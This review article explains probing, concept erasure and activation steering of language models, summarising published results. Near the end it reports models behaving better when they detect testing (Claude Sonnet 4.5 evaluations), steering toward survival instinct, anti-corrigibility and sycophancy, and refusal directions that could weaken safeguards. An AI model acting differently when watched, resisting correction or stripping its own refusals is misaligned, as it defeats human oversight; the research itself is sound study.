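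## If a concept can be read from a language model, does the model use it?

A language model doesn't necessarily use a concept that can be read from its activations. The activations can contain information that the model doesn't need for its task, so an accurate probe is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Researchers learned this mainly from small models between 2018 and 2020. Removing the concept from the activations and checking whether the output changes gives better evidence, but it is hard to remove one concept without damaging others.

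### How probes became a standard tool

A language model probe is similar to the classifier behind a CAV. According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), the main difference is that a probe often assigns one of many labels, such as parts of speech, instead of yes or no.

From about 2016, researchers trained probes to find out what language models had learned about grammar. A typical probe predicted the tense of the main verb or whether the subject was singular. If the probe was accurate, they concluded that the model represented the property, and some also concluded that the model relied on it.

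Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, as can a classifier on an image network. The probe's accuracy may therefore reveal little about how the model organises language.

### Probes that succeed on random labels

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might be labelled a verb everywhere it appeared. Language models don't learn these random labels in training, so a probe can only predict them by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

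Suppose there are two equally common tags, and 90 of 100 test words also appeared in the probe's training text. A probe that memorises a random tag for each word gets those 90 right and about half of the other 10, so it scores about 95%. If the same kind of probe scores 97% on the real tags, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 2 points. Most words have one usual part of speech, so memorising could explain nearly all of the real score.

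Hewitt and Liang ran this test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but even the linear probe memorised a lot.

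Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word is present from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

That explanation also reveals a weakness of control tasks. If some activations make memorising easier, the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests favoured the prompt-based probe.

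Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they used information besides position.

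### Readable but not needed

A selective probe shows that a property is easy to read from a model, but the model may still not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training models on data in which a property could not help with the task.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One set of models trained only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it couldn't help these models choose an answer. Other models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, with mixed tenses.

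Probes read tense about equally well after past-tense training and after ordinary training. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when probes read whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. The probe's training and test data contained different words, so memorised words can't explain the scores.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, tense could be read from the same type of network with only 63.1% accuracy after past-tense training and 63.8% after ordinary training. Both figures are above chance, so some of the unneeded information didn't come from pretrained vectors.

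Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, although this was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this information, which suggests that networks discard little irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

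These experiments used small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced. A modern language model learns to predict all sorts of text and probably does use tense somewhere, and the experiments don't show otherwise. They do show that a model doesn't necessarily need a concept just because a probe can read it, and the transformer results below support the same conclusion.

For some purposes, it is enough that a concept can be read from the model. For example, a probe meant to flag when a model writes something it represents as false doesn't need the model to use the probe's direction. The probe only has to keep working on new data, though truth probes sometimes fail on new kinds of sentences.

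### Removing a concept from the activations

If a model uses a concept, then removing the concept should make the model worse at its task. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a way to do this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Subtract from each activation its projection onto the classifier's weight vector. The classifier now gets the same reading from every input and is useless.
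3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

For example, if the weight vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation is (5, 0), the projection is 3. Step 2 subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with the weight vector is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained gender information that a linear classifier couldn't detect. This matters when testing whether a language model uses a concept, because the model's later layers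 are also nonlinear and might recover what INLP leaves behind.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested what BERT relies on. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. The paper used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Any damage to the activations could lower this accuracy, so they added two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the output step. If accuracy then recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

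The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When nothing was removed, BERT was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
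| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property from a language model and how much removing that property affected the model's performance (0.085, p = 0.87). Probes identified phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt performance. Probe accuracy was lowest for grammatical relations, yet removing them caused the largest drop in performance.

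The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test would have missed a fairly strong link. Probe accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for types of name but only 11% for grammatical relations.

The phrase boundaries are a better argument, but BERT may use them slightly to work out a missing word, and not at all to repeat a visible one. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends cut accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal cut it to 57.3%.

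The large drops have a different problem, because INLP evidently removed other information along with the grammatical relations. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves 30. Restoring the grammatical relations raised accuracy only to 74%.

### Erasing a concept in one step

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection that removes the difference of means can hide a concept from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the space less.

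*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves why this works. Linear classifiers can do no better than ignoring the activations if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction holds because a linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If the positive and negative examples have the same average activation, every linear classifier therefore gives them the same average output.

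Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

r(a) = a − [ w · (a − μ) / (w · d) ] d

Here a is an activation, μ is the average of all activations, and d is the difference of means. The vector w is d multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which corrects for how the activations normally vary. LEACE measures the concept along w, as a classifier would, but subtracts it along d.

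In the earlier example, a network adds (1, 0) for each unit of cat and (1, 1) for each unit of happy. If the two are unrelated, d points along (1, 0) and w along (1, −1). The text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 has the activation (5, 3). For simplicity, we assume that the average activation is zero. LEACE subtracts 2 × (1, 0), which gives (3, 3), so cat is 0 and happy is still 3. An INLP round that found (1, −1) would subtract along that same direction, which gives (4, 4), so cat is 0 but happy has risen to 4.

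### What the removal tests show with better tools

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows word accuracy after each kind of removal and after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model again scored 94%.

| Property | INLP | Random | LEACE | Random |
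|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, broad | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses them. Removing a property with LEACE always did more damage than random removal, so BERT does seem to use all three, but far less than the original drops suggested. For grammatical relations, the drop shrinks from 87 points in the original study to 7.

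The main conclusion of Elazar and colleagues still looks right. Broad part of speech was the easiest of the three for a probe to read, and removing it with LEACE had the smallest effect. The layer where a concept is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where removing it has the largest effect. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and found the largest effect in layer 11, although probes read it best in earlier layers.

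Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models. They fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited activations on to the second layer, fitted LEACE there, and so on. They measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model depends on something in those directions.

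The damage may not come only from losing parts of speech. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by ignoring context and guessing from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech should do better than that. The edits probably also pushed the activations into regions that never occur in normal use.

### When two concepts go together

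Even perfect erasure causes problems when the concept is associated with something else the model needs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved this for linear erasure and tested it on image models, but the argument applies to any activations.

One of their cases was chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Suppose 80% of X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose also that an eraser has made the tube unreadable within each diagnosis, so collapsed-lung images average m₁ and the others average m₀, with or without a tube. The overall averages are then 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ with a tube and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀ without. These are equal only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear classifier can read the diagnosis either.

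Erasing the tube from the whole collection therefore either removes the linear signal for the diagnosis or leaves the tube readable among patients with the same diagnosis. If accuracy drops in a removal test, the model may have used the erased concept or something associated with it.

### Comparison with TCAV's significance test

Control tasks and TCAV's test both guard against results that a meaningless concept could produce. Passing TCAV's test is at least some evidence that the model uses the concept, because the test involves the model's output. Control tasks don't, so passing one supports only the claim that the concept can be read from the model.

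The random-removal control in amnesic probing is a closer match to TCAV's test. Amnesic probing has the advantage of measuring the size of the effect. A concept with a trivial influence can pass TCAV's test, but removing it would barely change the model's accuracy. TCAV's advantage is that it stays close to real activations because it considers only tiny steps, while removing a concept can produce activations that no real input would.

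Neither comparison with random directions tests whether the vector encodes only the concept it is named after. If a "striped" vector also encodes grass, removing it may do more damage than removing a random direction, even when the network ignores stripes. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct concept labels after the removal, which catches some of these cases. They acknowledge that this can't catch them all, because the model may use the labels to compensate for other information it lost.

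### TCAV on text

In 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues used CAVs to test how sensitive text classifiers of abusive language are to implicit, as opposed to explicit, abuse. They used the average activation of the positive examples as the CAV to avoid depending on a choice of random negative examples.

This removes one source of noise but may add a bias, because what all texts have in common is not subtracted. If the average text has the activation (10, 0) and the average abusive text has (10, 2), the difference of means is (0, 2), which represents only abuse. The average of the positive examples is (10, 2), which mostly represents what all texts have in common.

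*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) contains the most direct test of TCAV on text. The researchers paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, each time changing only what a review said about one aspect of the restaurant, which was the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. For example, a review that praised the lobster might be rewritten to complain about it. The originals and rewrites together made 15,089 texts.

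The difference between the classifier's outputs on the two versions is then the true effect of the concept. For a BERT model that predicts one to five stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise level from bad to good raised it by 0.75.

Abraham and colleagues compared these effects with the estimates of several explanation methods, none of which saw the rewritten version. They measured errors in direction by cosine distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an estimate at right angles to the truth. The results for the five-star BERT model include two simple baselines:

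| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Random estimate | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Output for a different review with the desired labels, minus output for the original | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Average output for reviews with the new label, minus average for the old label | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |

TCAV was no better than random on direction and worse than random on size. Its error in direction stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four types of classifier tested, with two, three or five possible ratings.

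This is a poor result, but the comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues used the slope for each review instead of TCAV's usual score, the share of slopes that are positive. They also trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't. The "food" vector therefore pointed towards mentions of food, not praise of it, and TCAV could not distinguish edits that made the food better from edits that made it worse. A method that gives the same estimate for an edit and its opposite will have an average error of 1 over the two, however good its vector is.

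That can't be the whole explanation, because INLP wasn't given the direction of the edit either, yet it matched the best baseline on direction. But INLP estimates the effect of removing a concept, and some of the edits did remove one. A fairer test of TCAV would use a CAV that separates praise of the food from complaints about it.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark of this kind. A language model writes each text from a list of facts, such as a patient's symptoms, and the researchers specify in advance which facts influence which. When they change one fact, the facts that depend on it change too, and the model rewrites the text.

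They tested TCAV only in combination with ConceptSHAP, to rank concepts by importance. They print two rankings, one for a classifier of diseases and one for a predictor of workplace violence, and in each, TCAV found one of the three most important concepts.

LEACE also did badly on the disease data, the only dataset it was tested on. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best method, which looks for a similar text that already has the desired fact. LEACE put pairs of effects in the right order 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. One likely reason is that symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together, so erasing one from the activations also removes some of the evidence for the others.

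## How are concept directions used to steer language models?

Researchers steer a language model by adding a concept direction to its activations while it generates text. Adding a "cheerful" vector, for example, should make the text more cheerful, and subtracting it should make the text gloomier. TCAV calculates the effect of an infinitely small step along such a vector, whereas steering takes a large step and runs the rest of the model on the result.

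### Steering image models

Vision researchers edited pictures this way years before anyone steered a language model. In 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala did it with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They averaged the lists that produced several pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions, and added the average for men with neutral expressions. The generator turned the result into pictures of smiling men.

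In 2017, Upchurch and colleagues applied the same idea to the activations of an image classifier, in a method called deep feature interpolation. To make a face in a photograph smile, they took similar faces with and without a smile, subtracted the mean activation of the second group from that of the first, and added the difference to the photograph's activation. A classifier doesn't generate images, so they searched for an image that would produce the new activation.

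Researchers can also use a CAV to correct a classifier that relies on a shortcut, as Anders et al. (2022) did. Suppose a skin cancer classifier treats rulers as a sign of melanoma, and the CAV for "ruler" is v = (0.6, 0.8). If a photograph's activation has a projection of 3 onto v, and photographs without rulers average 1, then subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from the activation lowers its projection to that average. The correction depends on how well the vector isolates rulers. If the vector also encodes melanoma, subtracting it removes real evidence of disease.

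### The formula and the choices behind it

Most steering methods for language models use one formula:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the model's activation at some layer and text position, v is the concept direction, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The later layers then do their usual calculations on a′ instead of a. The formula leaves four choices to the user:

- **Layer.** An early push passes through more of the model's calculations. A late one may come after the model has already used the information.
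- **Text position.** A vector added only to the first few tokens affects later text indirectly, when later positions draw on earlier ones. A vector added at every new token pushes again at each step.
- **Strength.** A weak push may do nothing, and a strong one can make the text incoherent.
- **Normalisation.** Adding (3, 4) at strength 2 is the same as adding (0.6, 0.8) at strength 10, so a strength means little without the vector's length. The activation's own length matters too, since a push of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 far more than one of length 200.

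### How steering relates to TCAV

Let h be the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to some output score. For a small α,

h(a + αv) ≈ h(a) + α · (∇h(a) · v)

The term in brackets is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues compute for each image in TCAV. It predicts how much steering changes the score when α is very small. For example, if the sensitivity is 0.6, steering with α = 0.01 should raise the score by about 0.006.

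For larger steps along a concept vector, a prediction based on the slope can have the wrong sign. Suppose that moving a distance z along the vector changes the score by z − 0.5z². The slope at zero is 1, so TCAV counts this input as positive, but any step longer than 2 lowers the score.

| Step | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.095 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
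| 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | +3 | −1.5 |

A step of 1 helps half as much as predicted, and a step of 3 does the opposite of what the user wanted. Even if every input had a positive slope, giving a TCAV score of 1, steering at full strength could still have the opposite effect from the one intended.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured a model's behaviour at many steering strengths. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist, and recorded the probability of the answer that matched the persona. The probability rose roughly in a straight line for strengths between −1 and 1, then levelled off, forming an S-shaped curve.

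The curve should be S-shaped if each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the matching answer's probability to the other answer's. For example, if the matching answer starts at 10% and each unit of strength adds 2 to its log-odds, strengths of 1, 2 and 3 raise its probability to 45%, 86% and 98%. The slope stays useful over a wide range of strengths if one applies it to the log-odds instead of the probability.

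Bigelow and colleagues found that examples of the persona's answers in the prompt add to the log-odds too. Their formula is

log-odds = b + s·α + γ·N^(1−δ)

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting level, and the researchers fit s, γ and δ to the data. The exponent is below 1, so each further example counts for less. On held-out strengths, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also predicted how many examples it would take to tip the model into the persona at a given strength.

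This is strong evidence for a simple rule, but only over a limited range. For some personas the rule held only for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and for others between −3 and 3. Much larger strengths broke the pattern. In one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers also fitted averages over many one-word answers, which are much simpler than free text.

### Vectors that reproduce a sentence

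Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vectors" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per position in its residual stream. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, without changing the model, until adding it made the model write that sentence.

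Adding the vector at layer 6 or 7 gave a BLEU score of 100, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap, and adding it only at the first position still gave over 99. Adding it to the input vectors gave 34, and adding it just before the output step gave 7.

Each of these vectors represents a sentence, and training can find one whether or not the model uses such vectors on ordinary text. To get a vector closer to a concept, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and took the difference between the two groups' means. Adding this difference to a review's vector could reverse the review's sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, a complaint about bland desserts stayed the same, but at 1.5 it called the desserts tasty. Large strengths often produced repetitive text, such as a sentence that kept repeating the word "bitter".

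The results matched those of some systems built for this task, though the best specialised systems did much better. The main drawback was the computation required, since every sentence needed its own round of optimisation.

### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

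1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run both through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt.

With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues chose such examples by hand, showing the best of three completions for vectors they had already found to work.

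In larger tests, a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank prompt raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. It hardly changed the model's answers on a benchmark of general knowledge. Vectors for other topics had smaller effects, typically making the topic 5 to 20 percentage points more frequent, and the one for "art" failed.

In the sentiment test, two newer models, OPT and LLaMA-3, had to continue film reviews with the opposite opinion. Disfluency measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, so lower is better.

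| Model and task | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering worked in all four cases, and the text became less fluent each time. Turner and colleagues report the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but they used LLaMA-3, while the strongest competing method used OPT. On OPT, activation addition succeeded 56% of the time. The competing method succeeded 62% of the time, but its text was far less fluent, with a disfluency of 67.

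"Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering" argues that steering shows models use directions like "love minus hate", which a probe can't show. But a vector can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use it, and a single pair of prompts is weak evidence that it does, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and typical context as well as in sentiment.

### Representation engineering

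Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined reading and steering in one programme. They first prompted the model with a template about the concept. For truthfulness, the template contains a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model would output its assessment. Without the template, the same examples gave much less accurate readings.

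For behaviours such as honesty, researchers can tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in another, and record its activations at each token of the same statement under both instructions.

Zou and colleagues then pair up the activations, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, −1) and (−4, 1). The signs are mixed because nobody has sorted the examples into true and false, so the average difference is zero. But the differences vary much more along the first axis than the second, so PCA returns (1, 0). Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector, and usually need between 5 and 128 pairs to find it.

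PCA finds the direction along which the data varies most, which may not be the concept. If the pairs differ more in length or topic than in truthfulness, the direction will track length or topic. PCA also doesn't show which end of the direction is "true". The researchers describe the method as unsupervised, but they use a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

They offer three ways to change a model's behaviour:

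- Use the reading vector, which is the same for every input.
- Compute a new "contrast vector" for each input by running it with two opposite instructions and subtracting the activations.
- Fine-tune a small set of extra weights so that the model produces the shifted activations by itself.

Researchers can add a steering vector to a model's activation, remove the activation's component along the vector, or push the activation further toward whichever side of the concept it is already on.

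The best-known result is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The model has to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (a variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 42.3% | 47.5% |
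| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector produced the paper's headline gain of 18.1 points, from 35.9% to 54.0%. This method computes a new vector for every question and takes more than three times as much computation. The fixed reading vector gained only 6.5 points on the larger model and 3.1 on the smaller one. These results are good evidence that changing activations can make answers more truthful, but weaker evidence that one fixed "truthful" direction accounts for most of the improvement.

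Zou and colleagues also describe four kinds of test for a vector: whether it predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether putting it back restores performance. Their experiments mostly cover the first two.

### Contrastive activation addition

A vector from one pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including irrelevant ones. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; often cited as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of contrast pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one has the answer letter for the behaviour and the other has the letter for its opposite.

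The vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter:

v = (1/n) · Σ [ a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter) ]

The letters also differ within a pair, and the researchers found that activations always separate by letter. If the matching answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, the letter difference cancels out. One question contributes the behaviour plus "A minus B" and another contributes the behaviour plus "B minus A", so their average is the behaviour alone.

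Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and found the largest effects at about layer 13 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They gave the vectors for different behaviours the same length, but let the length vary between layers because the residual stream grows as it passes through the model. They acknowledge that this could distort the comparison between layers.

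The table shows the average probability that the 13B model gave to the matching answer on 50 new questions per behaviour. "Corrigibility" here means accepting changes that people want to make to the model, and "myopic reward" means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The last two columns show results with an added system prompt, a standing instruction to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Instruction only | Instruction and vector |
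|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The vector had a larger effect than the instruction for four of these six behaviours, and combining the two had the largest effect for five. The exception was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where adding the vector slightly lowered the score. The researchers acknowledge that better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

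They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from the 7B model. Adding the vectors raised the ratings for all six behaviours in the table, including sycophancy, so a vector built from answer letters can also affect ordinary prose. Large strengths made the text worse, so the researchers limited the range. On a general knowledge test, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with steering at strength 1 in either direction.

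Steering sometimes undid the effects of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning against myopic answers, the 7B model's average rating for myopia was 0.92 without the vector and 6.00 with it. After fine-tuning against survival instinct, its rating for that behavior was zero with or without the vector.

A vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and had a larger effect at some earlier ones. This is probably because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector that barely affects a layer's output passes through it almost intact. The effect fell sharply from about layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then.

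### Persona vectors and universal steering

Writing contrast pairs takes work, and newer methods automate it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this it automatically produces one group of activations with the trait and one without, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means. Users can subtract this vector to suppress an unwanted trait that appeared during fine-tuning, or project activations onto it to monitor the trait.

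Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that adding and subtracting these vectors can control several traits at once.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for finding the vector with a nonlinear classifier. They train the classifier to detect the concept in a layer's activations, then compute the gradient of the classifier's output for each training example. The concept vector is the direction along which these gradients are largest overall. For example, gradients of (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (2, 0) give the direction (1, 0). The method then gives this direction more weight, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

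If the classifier were linear, every gradient would lie along its weight vector, and the method would return an ordinary CAV. Unlike TCAV, the method takes gradients of the added classifier's output, not the model's own, so they show what helps to detect the concept. To test whether this also steers the model, the researchers add a vector of length 1, multiplied by a strength, at every layer and position.

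In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to restate a Python program and steered them towards JavaScript. The new method got the best average ratings from GPT-4o, while vectors from PCA never produced a valid translation. When the researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs, 14 worked and the other needed one bracket removed. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

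Their other examples are less conclusive. They steered Llama between two people called Newton, the physicist Isaac and the American football player Cam. With the new vector for Cam, the model correctly described his career, while with vectors from PCA and linear regression it made false claims, such as that Newton invented baseball. But with the new vector for Isaac, the model answered a question about Cam Newton by describing "Cam Newton" as an English mathematician born in 1646. The researchers counted this as a success, although the answer merges the two people and gets Isaac's birth year wrong.

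Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why a vector that detects a concept can also steer a model towards it. For example, English and Chinese are trivial to tell apart because they use different characters, but that is no reason to expect the same vector to make a model translate.

They published an expanded version in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the expanded study covers 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Finding a vector required fewer than 500 examples and took under a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude, because steering requires access to the activations. Researchers have also found directions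 that affect whether a model refuses a request, so anyone with that access may be able to weaken its safeguards.

The methods differ mainly in how they find the vector and where they add it:

| Method | How researchers find the vector | Where they add it |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent for one sentence | One or more layers, at the first position or all positions |
| Turner and colleagues | Difference between two prompts | One layer, at the start of the prompt |
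| Zou and colleagues, reading vector | PCA on differences between pairs | Several layers |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Average difference over hundreds of pairs | One layer, at every position after the prompt |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Gradients of a nonlinear classifier | Nearly every layer, at every position |

### Steering as a way to test models

Steering can also help to evaluate a model before release. Panickssery and colleagues suggest using it to look for hidden unwanted behaviour. If adding a small multiple of a steering vector produces the behaviour, some ordinary input might produce it too. Finding no such effect is some reassurance, although the vector might represent the behaviour poorly.

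Anthropic used steering when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Models can often detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. This suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. Strong steering can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways, so such results are convincing only if random vectors of the same length worsen its behaviour less.

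### Did steering descend from TCAV?

Language model steering comes only partly from work on concept vectors in vision. Zou and colleagues make the clearest link, citing Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV as earlier work on locating concepts in networks. They cite Radford and colleagues and Upchurch and colleagues on editing images. They also applied their method to CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and detected emotions in pictures of a cartoon character with 61% to 74% accuracy.

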